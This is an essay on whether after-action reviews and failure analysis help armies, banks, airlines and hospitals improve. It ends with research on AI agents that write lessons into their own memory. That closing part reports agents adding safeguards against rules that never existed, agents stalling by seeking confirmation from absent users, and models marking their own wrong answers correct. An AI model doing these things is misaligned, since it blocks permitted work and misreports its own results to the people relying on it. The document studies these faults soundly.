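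Ellis and Davidi also interviewed ten soldiers from each company about why they had succeeded or failed. At the start, soldiers in both companies named about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. After a week, those who had reviewed their successes named 7.3 causes for a success, while the others still named 4.0. When the second company also began reviewing its successes, its figure rose to 7.1. This shows fairly clearly that soldiers think harder about their successes when asked to. But the researchers did not check whether the causes were right, so a soldier who found a point by luck might still have named seven plausible causes.

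### Whether a review finds the cause

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only studies that measured performance both before and after a review, so all 46 samples come from people who performed at least twice on comparable tasks. Forty of the 46 samples come from simulations, and participants had just over three review sessions on average. People also repeated similar tasks in the individual experiments. Ellis and Davidi's soldiers navigated one route after another, and Jarrett's teams fought their test missions all on the map they had already used for practice.

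In later studies, participants also repeat the task. Muñoz et al. (2020), who call research on long-term effects meagre, randomly assigned 84 people to train on a fire-emergency simulator with or without reviews, and tested them on it again about 12 weeks later. In *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting* (Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), Swiss teams used a debriefing app between two inductions of anaesthesia. In a small randomised trial from 2026, *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, teamwork improved by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without one, though trainees rated the facilitated reviews more effective. Both groups had reviews, so practice could account for some of the gain.

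None of these experiments tested whether the cause people named in a review was the real one. The participants' improvement is only indirect evidence that it was, because a review can help in other ways. Spending another 15 minutes thinking about a task may help, and so may knowing that a commander will ask about it tomorrow. Team members can also learn what the others were trying to do, or become more willing to speak up.

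*How organizations learn*, an in-depth analysis of reviews in an Israeli F-16 squadron, describes pilots making sense of what had happened and correcting errors, but also comparing themselves with each other, keeping each other in line, teaching newcomers the squadron's ways and bonding. A pilot could fly better the next day for any of these reasons, even if the squadron had misunderstood why the last flight went badly.

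Results can also improve after a review by luck, just as an AI agent can do better by luck when an engineer changes its instructions and reruns it. If 60% of convoys over the pass arrive on time whatever anyone does, and the agency holds a review after every late one, most reviews will be followed by an on-time convoy even though the reviews have no effect.

A better test of causal insight would compare three groups in a simulator where the researchers had chosen the cause of the failure. One group would hold a normal review, another would spend the same time discussing the task in general, and a facilitator would steer the third towards a plausible but wrong cause. If the third group improved as much as the first, the benefit could not come from finding the right cause. The researchers should also change the task afterwards so that the same cause operates in an unfamiliar setting. A team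 that had only improved on one map would then lose most of its advantage.

Army units can benefit from reviews without naming the right cause every time, because the next battle gives them a chance to find out. Suppose a unit's review identifies the cause of a recurring problem half the time, and the next battle shows whether it was right. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of three is right is

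1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

If an agency's explanation of how its earthquake response went has a 50% chance of being right, the agency may not find out whether it is right for years. A military unit can test its explanation of one battle in the next, but the result may be unclear, since the unit may win because the enemy made a mistake. Even a noisy test, though, can expose an explanation that is badly wrong.

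Companies often lack this test because they hold the review after the project ends. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project and realised that the team had rediscovered mistakes from two earlier attempts. A company can get closer to the Army's arrangement by splitting a project into stages and reviewing each one in time to change the next. The relief agency could hold a short review at each depot. These reviews would help with loading and radio calls, which recur at every stage, but not with the decision to take the mountain road, which the dispatcher made only once.

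Technology has done little so far to close this gap. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* examined 113 reviews in 91 studies and found that in 92% of them technology helped with the task itself, as a flight simulator does. AI has begun to help with the analysis. For example, researchers have designed a standard template for the US Air Force's contracting reports and built a prototype that uses AI to extract insights from them. This could reveal that many teams blamed the same thing, though they may have done so only because the template included a question about it.

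There is more direct evidence on whether AI can identify the cause of a failure, but it comes from software tasks. Shen and colleagues replayed failed AI agent runs and found that language models given the records of those runs rarely identified the decisive step. An agency that uses a model to explain why its convoy was late can't replay the event to check the answer. Until someone runs a similar test on human teams, a model's explanation is most useful as one more possible explanation for the group to consider, alongside the checkpoint log.

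## Whether organisations improve after rare events

The trials of after-action reviews tested people who soon repeated a similar task. Organisations find it harder to tell whether they have improved, because the events that matter most to them may be years apart. Suppose the relief agency loses a convoy to a landslide about once every ten years, and rewrites its rules after the latest loss. Even if the new rules are useless, the agency has a 37% chance of going the next ten years without another loss. The chance of going without one falls to 5% only over a period of thirty years.

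Researchers therefore pool events from many organisations, such as all the airlines in a country, and test whether those that have had more failures perform better afterwards. Several studies have found that they do. But a common statistical method can produce the same apparent improvement from random numbers, and organisations can also become more confident without improving.

### The feeling of having learned

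*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) described *superstitious learning*, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions affected the results. The idea goes back to an experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner published in 1948. Food dropped into a pigeon's cage at regular intervals, whatever the pigeon did, and many pigeons began to repeat what they had been doing when it arrived.

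Organisations are most likely to draw false lessons from experience when results hardly depend on what they do. Suppose 95% of convoys arrive on time by either road in a mild winter. A dispatcher who starts with the mountain road and sticks with whatever works has about a 60% chance of ten on-time trips in a row. The dispatcher will then feel like an expert on the mountain road, although the valley road would have done just as well. In a harsh winter, when nearly every convoy is late, the dispatcher may keep switching roads in search of one that works.

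Targets can have the same effect. If the agency calls a month successful when it beats the recent average, the target follows performance so closely that success becomes almost a matter of chance. Levitt and March add that companies promote managers for good results, so top executives tend to overestimate how far they can control risks.

### Banks that thought they were good at mergers

Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, looked for superstitious learning in corporate acquisitions, where it is hard to tell whether a past decision succeeded. Once one bank has absorbed another, the acquired bank no longer has its own accounts, so managers may take the number of deals they have done as a measure of their skill. Intel's managers, by contrast, were unsure why their chip factories worked so well, so they copied existing ones down to the colour of the walls.

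Zollo surveyed large American banks in 1996 and analysed 167 acquisitions that 29 of them had made between 1986 and 1995. Managers rated each past acquisition on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo compared the buyer's share returns over the three years after each deal with those of companies of similar size and valuation. The managers' ratings had almost no correlation with these relative returns (0.06).

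Banks that rated more of their earlier acquisitions as successful did worse after the next one. For each standard deviation increase in the share rated successful, about 38 percentage points, the three-year return was 21 points lower. The effect was stronger in banks that had made more acquisitions, and weaker in banks that had written more manuals, checklists and planning models for them. In the table, which adds up the coefficients from Zollo's fullest model, "high" means one standard deviation above average.

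| Earlier acquisitions | Written tools | Change in return per standard deviation of believed success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | −14 points |
| High | Average | −32 points |
| Average | High | +5 points |
| High | High | −13 points |

Zollo concluded that heavy investment in written tools cancels the harm from a bank's belief in its own record. The calculations support this for a bank with average experience, but a very experienced bank would still do worse the more it believed in its record. Zollo argues that written tools help because people who write a manual have to state which actions lead to which results, which exposes their assumptions to colleagues.

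There are other possible explanations. A run of good results tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, though this does not easily explain why the effect grew with experience. Share returns also measure results against what investors expected, so a decent deal could disappoint investors who had come to expect good ones from a bank. The managers gave all their ratings in 1996, when they knew how later deals had gone. The sample is also small, though *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

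### Airlines with varied accidents

Airlines get clearer feedback than merging banks, because a crash is clearly a failure. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, followed 310 American airlines through 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. They tested whether an airline's events over the previous three years, with recent events weighted more heavily, predicted a lower rate of events in the current year.

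They also measured how varied the causes were. They sorted causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and mechanical failure, and calculated

variety = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of causes of each type. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

| One standard deviation more of | Later events per 100,000 departures |
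|---|---|
| Recent accidents and incidents | 0.2 fewer |
| Variety of causes within each event | 0.9 fewer |
| Variety of causes across events | 1.7 fewer |

The average was about four events per 100,000 departures, so varied causes were associated with a large improvement and the number of events alone with a small one. An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety might help. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane and had an accident. Within a year, another of its planes lost oil from both engines in flight because mechanics had forgotten to replace some covers. Each case alone looked like employee carelessness, but together they led the airline to notice that its pressure for on-time departures had rushed both the pilot and the mechanics.

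If airlines fixed the causes that investigators identified, an airline that had suffered from one type of cause should later have suffered less from it. The study found this pattern only among accidents with a single cause. The benefit of varied causes also did not extend to the 12 largest airlines, which improved as the whole industry gained experience. The measure of variety relies on official reports, and careful investigators tend to find more causes, so some airlines may have more varied records partly because their accidents were better investigated.

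In a 2010 study, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined records of more than 4,600 space launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They found that a launch was more likely to succeed if the organisation had already had more failures, and that knowledge gained from failure lasted longer than knowledge gained from success. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that they found little significant learning from success.

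Desai used two shuttle flights to illustrate that NASA learned much less from the same kind of event when nobody died. Insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little about it. After insulation destroyed Columbia, investigators recommended 29 changes.

### Learning found in random numbers

Madsen and Desai's result may come partly from their method. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed that the usual test for learning, which predicts each result from an organisation's total past successes and total past failures, can indicate learning where none exists.

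Suppose that exactly every fourth convoy is late, year after year, so that the agency never improves. These are the first eight trips.

| Trip | Earlier trips on time | Earlier trips late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | On time |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | On time |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | On time |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Late |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | On time |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | On time |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | On time |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Late |

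An ordinary regression on these trips estimates that each earlier punctual trip raises the chance of a delay by 30 percentage points and each earlier late trip lowers it by 90. Among the four trips with no earlier delay, only the last is late, and it has the most successes behind it. The same is true of the next four trips, and must be true of any group that ends in a failure, so the regression estimates a positive effect of successes on delays. But trips 5 to 8 follow many more successes than trips 1 to 4 and are late no more often. The regression offsets those extra successes by estimating a negative effect of earlier failures.

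The distortion is smaller in longer records, but it does not go away. Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure. In one such series, each past failure seemed to cut the risk of another by 3.1 percentage points, more than the whole risk. Running totals also drift upwards instead of varying around a fixed level, so the usual significance test gave a false alarm about half the time instead of the expected 5%.

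One study examined American liver transplants, about 1% of which ended in the patient's death within a day. When the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones, the usual method of estimating learning found that each past death at a hospital lowered the risk to later patients by 0.35 percentage points. With the real deaths, it found a reduction of 0.17 points. Anyone who saw only the result for real deaths would have reported strong evidence of learning, although the method found an effect twice as large in random data.

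Their own method counts only failures among the most recent attempts. In simulated data, it found no learning when there was none and, on average, the right amount when there was some. It found no sign of learning in more than 111,000 transplants. A patient was about 70% more likely to die within a day if the previous transplant patient at the same hospital had done so, though the true increase could be much smaller or larger. Earlier deaths, up to ten operations back, generally made no difference.

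This is good evidence that hospitals did not improve quickly after a death, but a hospital that changed its training a year later would not show up. Bennett and Snyder do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, whose methods all differ in some way. They name both the launch study and the airline study among those that used similar models, but the launch study is more exposed to the error. In that study, Madsen and Desai counted both successes and failures to date, and they found the sort of contrast that the error can create. In the airline study, Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window and left out past successes, which is closer to the recommended method. However, they included each airline's age, which rises with every uneventful year and might bring back some of the problem.

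The overall failure rate of space launches does not show whether individual organisations improve. Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) state in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail and that the rate has not significantly improved in fifty years. Individual organisations could still have learned if inexperienced ones kept joining. For example, if established launchers fail 2% of the time, newcomers fail 15% of the time, and newcomers always make a quarter of the launches, the overall rate stays at 5.25% even if each newcomer later improves.

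### Organisations that drop out of the record

An industry's average accident rate can fall because dangerous organisations close, even if none of the others improves, and newcomers can raise the average enough to hide real learning. Suppose ten airlines have two accidents per 100,000 flights and ten others have eight, so the average airline has five. If half of the dangerous airlines go bankrupt, the average falls to four, although no airline has become safer. The press release on the launch study cites research showing that older airlines have fewer accidents, which could be partly because few dangerous airlines survive long. Comparing each airline with itself over time deals with bankruptcies much better than an industry average does. When Haunschild and Sullivan checked their results this way, the benefit of varied accident causes remained.

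Jerker Denrell, an organisational researcher, pointed out in 2003 that managers who study other companies mostly see survivors, which makes risky practices look better than they are. For example, 100 cautious companies might each earn 5% a year, while half of 100 bold ones earn 12% and the other half lose 10% and close. A visitor who arrives afterwards would find that every surviving bold company earns more than every cautious one. Including those that closed, the bold companies earned an average of 1%.

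### A lesson's path through an army

Armies have built systems so that lessons don't depend on who happens to remember them. In 1985 the US Army set up the Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to collect reports from exercises and operations, analyse them and publish handbooks. Other offices decide whether to change doctrine, training or equipment. NATO calls a lesson "identified" when someone has worked out what to change, and "learned" only after someone has made the change and checked that it works.

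The modern tourniquet shows how long this can take. It went through every stage, though military doctors rather than the Fort Leavenworth centre did most of the work.

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Collection | Casualty records from Vietnam showed many soldiers dying of bleeding from an arm or leg |
| Analysis | Military doctors concluded that early tourniquets would have saved many of them, and that the fear of losing limbs was exaggerated |
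| Publication | In 1996 new guidelines for special operations medics recommended tourniquets under fire |
| Change | Some elite units adopted them early, but the Army did not issue modern ones widely until about 2005 |
| Verification | Surgeons at a military hospital in Baghdad began recording results in 2006 |

The surgeons found that about 90% of patients survived if they got a tourniquet before going into shock, compared with about 10% of those who got one afterwards. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because soldiers already in shock were usually worse hurt. A later review by Brian Eastridge and colleagues gives more convincing evidence that American deaths from bleeding limbs fell, from about 23 a year before 2006 to three or four a year by 2011. Total battlefield deaths also fell, but by much less.

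About nine years passed between the guidelines and general issue, and during that time soldiers died for lack of knowledge that was already in print. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found the same weakness across the armed forces in 1995. Units kept repeating many of the same mistakes in exercises and operations, although the services had been collecting lessons for years. The auditors blamed incomplete collection, too little analysis of trends, and a failure to check whether the problems had been fixed.

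In May 1986 an electrical short shut down the engine of an American Delta rocket soon after launch. Eleazer writes in *Launch failures* that the larger Titan IV programme ignored the lessons. In 1998 a Titan IV with damaged wiring short-circuited and was destroyed in flight.

Staff turnover makes such lapses more likely. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, simulated organisations in which only a long sequence of actions by different people produced a result. Replacing people hurt performance badly, because each person's knowledge was useful only if the next person knew how to continue. Replacing those closest to the final step did the most damage. Military officers change posts every few years, so the person who has to carry out a lesson may never have met the one who learned it. In October 2025 the US Army merged Training and Doctrine Command, the centre's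 parent command, into a new Transformation and Training Command, and a merger like this can also leave nobody responsible for an unfinished change.

### What helps an organisation improve

An organisation first needs enough events to tell whether it has improved. The 12 largest airlines each had about three accidents or incidents a year. An airline that halved its rate would expect seven or eight over five years instead of 15, and if its rate had not changed, it would have eight or fewer less than 4% of the time. Few armies or relief agencies get this kind of feedback on their worst failures. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for learning from failure comes from settings with fairly clear causes and few failures. They consider it uncertain whether the same holds for innovation, where causes are obscure and most attempts fail.

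People also have to be willing to report what went wrong. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. Most said perhaps 2% to 5%, but said that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. Employees who expect blame have good reason to hide the small failures that an organisation could learn from with the least harm.

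Changing rules less often can also help. An agency that rewrites its rules after every late convoy never keeps one set long enough to see how well it works, and Levitt and March warn that such frequent changes tend to produce random drift. They also warn that leaders credit successes to themselves and blame failures on others, while supporters of a failed policy conclude that it wasn't pursued vigorously enough. A written forecast of what a change should achieve, and by when, makes both habits harder to keep up.

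None of this shows which lessons system works best, because hardly anyone has compared them. Bennett and Snyder suggest testing whether organisations that use a particular practice improve more after failures than those that do not. An army could introduce a follow-up office in half its brigades and compare how often each half repeats mistakes that observers have already recorded.

The relief agency is too small for that and can't wait thirty years for landslides. It can check whether drivers follow the new rules and whether convoys still stop under the unstable slope. If convoys still stop there, the lesson has already failed, even though no slide has hit a truck.

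## Lessons that AI agents write for themselves

The relief agency may wait years to learn whether a new rule works, and people read the rule before anyone follows it. An AI agent can write itself a lesson after one task and apply it a minute later in the next, often before anyone has read it. The agent keeps these lessons in its *lesson memory*. They change the text that the language model receives before each task, but not the model itself. Agents with a lesson memory do better in many tests, but they also store lessons drawn from bad luck, misunderstood requests and answers they wrongly marked as correct.

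### How a note gets into the store

Reflexion, a system from 2023, had an agent write a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it before trying again. ExpeL, from the same year, looked for insights that held across many training tasks. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports that ExpeL's model could add, edit, upvote or downvote an insight, and that the system deleted any insight whose score fell to zero. Reflexion's agents retried the same task, so they soon found out whether a reflection helped. ExpeL's insights had to help on different tasks, where a failure might have another cause.

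*ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a system that learns from both successes and failures. Suppose an agent exports the relief agency's records every night, and tonight's export fails.

1. A language model reads the record of the run and labels it a success or a failure, because real tasks rarely come with an answer key.
2. The program picks one of two instructions according to the label. The one for failures tells a model to work out why the run failed, then write down lessons or strategies for preventing the failure.
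3. The model writes up to three memory items. Each has a title, a one-sentence description, and one to three sentences of advice.
4. Before a later task, the program finds the items most relevant to it and adds them to the text that the agent reads.

The label covers the whole run, so it doesn't show which of the agent's many actions caused the result. The model that writes the lesson has to guess, as Lee, Choi and colleagues point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026). Language models are poor at attributing failures when they only read the record of a run and don't replay it.

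The system still looked useful when it came out. It raised an agent's success rate on 684 web-browsing tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%, according to figures that Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) cite in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*.

### A sound choice that fails by chance

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a lesson written after bad luck changes an agent's next decision. Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring tasks, such as exporting sales records every night, and gave each one two interchangeable tools. A log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs showed that the better tool had worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%.

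In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. If the better tool failed and the worse one succeeded in run 241, the totals would be 202 and 146, so the next run should still start with the better tool.

Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent chose one of the tools, and set the outcome to either a success or a temporary error. A model read the record of that run and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's published instructions with small changes. The same model, starting afresh, then saw the log, the previous result and one memory item, and named the tool it would try first next time. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki had publicly deposited the analysis plan beforehand.

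The table shows how often they chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one.

| Memory item | After the better tool failed | After the better tool succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant note | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Bare instruction to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 15.0% |

News of a failure might push readers towards the other tool even without a lesson, so Nakayashiki measured the effect of a failure both with matching lessons in memory and with the irrelevant note. A failure raised the rate from 0.1% to 11.6% with the lessons and from 0.1% to 0.4% with the note, so the increase was 11.2 percentage points larger with the lessons.

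The lesson contained no new information for readers, who already had the log and knew the tool had failed. But all they knew about their notes was that they came from earlier runs, so they may have thought the lesson was based on wider experience. The lesson from the failure had almost no effect on readers who heard that the better tool had just succeeded. A plain note repeating that the tool had failed might therefore have had some of the same effect, but Nakayashiki did not test one.

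Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points with this statement and 18.1 points without it. When the statement is missing, a recent failure could mean that the tool is broken today, so switching isn't clearly a mistake. But readers who got the irrelevant note had the same reason to worry and almost never switched.

### Which models carried the luck forward

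The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The other six models accounted for most of the average effect. Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions, and the table compares them with the original instructions.

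| Model | ReasoningBank's instructions | With a note on judging the decision | One instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note instead of a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
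| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| *All 11 models* | *11.6%* | *7.5%* | *3.1%* | *0.4%* |

In the sample task, the two tools work 84% and 60% of the time. If an agent switched tools as often as Qwen did, one unlucky run would lower its success rate by about 9 percentage points.

Models could switch to the worse tool even when their lessons didn't recommend it by name. Grok's lessons never named it, but Grok still switched in a tenth of cases. Two thirds of the lessons by Claude Opus 5.5 did name it, and Opus never switched. One of Opus's lessons called a single failure "expected variance". Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the models that switched wrote worse lessons or read them less carefully. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson recommended switching tools after an error during a run, but the model ignored that condition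 and applied the advice to its first choice in the next run.

In 1,024 answers, Kimi K3 never followed the bare instruction to use the worse tool. But a lesson it wrote itself after a chance failure led it to choose that tool 12.5% of the time. A developer who tested an agent only by planting bad instructions in its memory would miss this.

Lessons from lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool had happened to work, readers chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. ReasoningBank's instruction for failures may explain why lessons from failures did more harm, because it is worded as if the agent could have prevented whatever went wrong. The log also made clear that the worse tool was worse. Many agents have no such log, so a lucky success could mislead them more easily.

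The first remedy added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, since one outcome is not by itself evidence that the decision was right or wrong. Baron and Hershey's participants had accepted a similar principle and still judged physicians by their results. The added sentences lowered the average rate to 7.5%, but clearly helped only three of the six models. The second remedy used the same instruction for successes and failures and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. It lowered the average rate to 3.1% and clearly helped every model except Mistral. Because it made two changes at once, either might be responsible.

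The experiment was an easy test of both remedies in one respect, because none of its failures reflected a real breakdown. When a tool has really stopped working, a model that is allowed to change nothing might not store a warning. The remedies also need to be tested on real breakdowns before engineers rely on them.

### How early notes shape later ones

Nakayashiki's agents read one lesson once, whereas a deployed agent keeps adding notes, and its earlier notes affect the runs that produce later ones. Ye and colleagues tested ReasoningBank and a similar system, Agent Workflow Memory, on three sets of web-browsing tasks, repeating each experiment three times. They used GPT-5-mini and told the model that wrote the lessons whether each run had actually succeeded.

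On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of shopping sites, maps and forums, the agent without a memory succeeded 54.8% of the time. ReasoningBank raised this by 1.5 percentage points when the tasks came in their usual order, but with only three repeats, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 percentage points.

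The usual task order runs roughly from easy to hard in some parts of the set, so the agent starts by collecting lessons from tasks it can already do. Users don't sort their requests this way. The gap between the best and worst of three runs on one group of tasks also grew, from 4.4 points without a memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. An agent that learns as it goes has only one history, so its owner can't tell how it would have turned out with a different order of requests or different early chance events.

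When Ye and colleagues read the stored notes, they found several kinds of bad lesson:

- Many recommended using an API, a channel through which programs exchange data directly. The agent could only click and type in a browser.
- Some told the agent to ask the user for confirmation. No user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this could wait until its time ran out.
- One request said that the user ground their teeth and wanted something to help. The task's authors wanted the agent to find a mouth guard in the shop, but it recommended seeing a dentist, and the run counted as a failure. The lesson it stored was about gathering a patient's details before giving medical advice.
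- When a map site failed to load, an agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest line between two points on a globe. This sometimes gave an acceptable answer, so the agent saved the trick, and later runs used it more and more.

Only the last of these came from a lucky success, while the others arose because the model lacked information about what the agent could do or what the task required. Giving the model the errors the website had returned, the browser's limits and the marking criteria recovered 31% of what ReasoningBank had lost on shuffled tasks, but the agent still performed worse than it did with no memory.

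Other tests are more favourable. Jayaram and colleagues, at IBM, collected lessons from 147 training tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps and tried them on 168 new tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the new tasks without lessons and 89.3% with all 191 lessons. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with its full set, and to 55.4% with about 29 selected lessons. GLM-5 did no better with lessons than without them.

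In the IBM test, the lessons came from a fixed set of training runs, and the agent did not revise the lessons while working on the new tasks. That removes some of the dependence on order. But a company that sends an agent into an unfamiliar system has no training runs from that system.

### When the agent marks its own work

Ye and colleagues supplied the correct labels, but in real use the first step of the loop usually relies on a model's judgment. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The questions were graded slightly differently for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

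These mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 40% of its tasks wrong when its stored notes contain no errors. It marks 40% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones as correct, and trusts whatever it marks as correct. Out of 100 tasks, it stores 16 wrong answers and 54 right ones as trusted notes, so 23% of those notes are wrong. Reading the wrong notes makes it fail more often.

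Asadolahi and colleagues estimated that an agent querying databases became 0.38 points more likely to fail for every extra point of wrong notes in its trusted store. With that figure, the store in this example settles where new notes are as unreliable as old ones:

share of wrong notes = 0.4e / (0.4e + 0.9(1 − e)), where e = 0.40 + 0.38 × share of wrong notes

In the solution, about 33% of the notes are wrong, and the agent gets 53% of its tasks wrong instead of 40%. The model assumes a straight-line relationship and a steady stream of similar tasks, so it is better for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting how any particular agent will perform.

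Asking other models to check the grades did not help much. Three OpenAI models re-marked Haiku's answers, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. They tended to misgrade the same answers as Haiku. Asadolahi and colleagues proved that a second grade can correct the first only if its errors are different enough. A checker that looked up outside evidence met this condition. Using it to lower suspicious scores raised the correlation between stored scores and the truth from 0.22 to 0.81, compared with 0.32 when GPT-5.4 did the checking.

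The practical gains were smaller. On a set of database questions, the agent answered 52.4% correctly with no memory, 54.0% with a memory it graded itself, and 56.9% when a separate check lowered the inflated grades.

### Fixes for failures that never happened

A model can also invent the failure it tries to prevent. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that add safeguards to the software around an agent, such as a filter that blocks illegal moves in a board game. These safeguards are code rather than notes in a lesson memory, but a model proposes them the same way, by reading old runs and deciding what to prevent.

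The researchers showed five models records of games in which every move was legal and labeled as legal. One optional safeguard dealt with a type of violation that never occurred. The models switched it on in 0 of 60 trials when the games had no particular pattern, but in 15 of 60 when some games happened to include repeated visits to the same square. They often explained that repeated moves probably broke a special rule, although no such rule existed.

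Eleven of the 15 cases came from one model, GLM-5.1, so the rate says little about models in general. The conditions are more informative. When a model made one proposal, the invention appeared only if three things were true:

- The pattern resembled a rule from familiar board games. Other patterns, such as moves that shared a column, produced no false alarms in 180 trials.
- Nobody had said that the list of rules was complete.
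- The instructions told the model that it was looking at failing games and should remove the failures.

Changing any one of these brought the count to zero. ReasoningBank's instruction for failures resembles the third condition, and anyone who asks a hospital team or a dispatcher "what went wrong?" makes the same assumption.

Wang and colleagues then let models add safeguards over four rounds, with no way to remove them. The models adopted the imaginary rule in 11 of 60 sequences, even though the instructions no longer mentioned failures. The rule stayed because a safeguard against something that never happens can't cause a visible failure. On average, models added it in 5% of the rounds in which it was still absent. If that rate held for 20 rounds, the chance of acquiring it would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. When the program accepted a safeguard only if the model could cite a real failure that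 the safeguard prevented, the models never adopted the imaginary rule, and they still adopted both useful safeguards in all 60 sequences.

### Votes, links and counts

Requiring several agents to approve each lesson is one way to keep bad ones out. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compared the four runs and proposed lessons, and the system stored a lesson only if the first two models both approved it. Human annotators found that 5.0% of this system's stored lessons endorsed a mistake from the original run, compared with 11.0% for a version of ReasoningBank that also compared four runs and 22.0% when one agent reflected on its own run.

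Zhu and colleagues also measured the vote separately, on one set of proposed lessons.

| Who had to approve | Stored lessons that were correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| First reviewer | 90.0% | 90% | 60% |
| Second reviewer | 91.7% | 88% | 68% |
| Both reviewers | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |

If the reviewers made mistakes independently, both would approve a wrong lesson 13% of the time (0.40 × 0.32), so together they would reject 87% of wrong lessons, close to the 88% they did reject. The three judges of Haiku's answers, by contrast, agreed with each other and were usually wrong. This is probably because they had only their own knowledge to go on, while these reviewers could see the rules, the tools' responses and four attempts. How reliable agreement between models is therefore depends on the evidence they share.

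The vote's benefit to later work is less certain. In this system, it raised success on retail customer-service tasks from 87.1% to 88.6%. Adding a similar vote to the four-run version of ReasoningBank raised success only from 86.0% to 86.4%. A wrong lesson that gets through can still reduce success. In 60 trials on selected tasks, agents with one wrong lesson succeeded 40% of the time. Removing the lesson raised the success rate to 55%, and correcting it raised the rate to 65%.

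WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues, stores every lesson and links each one to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. The agent reads all the lessons first, and should open the full record if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. According to one stored rule, a task in a simulated home was finished once an object lay beside a lit lamp, but the record of the run it came from contradicted this.

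Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 with no memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links added. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it usually solved without a memory. It failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links added. When rerun without a memory, it failed 9.7% of the time, so many failures that people might blame on a bad lesson would have happened anyway.

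An agent can follow a link to catch a lesson that contradicts its record, as with the lamp. But several causes often fit the same record, and better software won't change that. For example, an agent that opens the record of an unlucky export will see that the tool failed, but it can't tell from the record that the failure was bad luck unless the record also includes the tool's long-run results.

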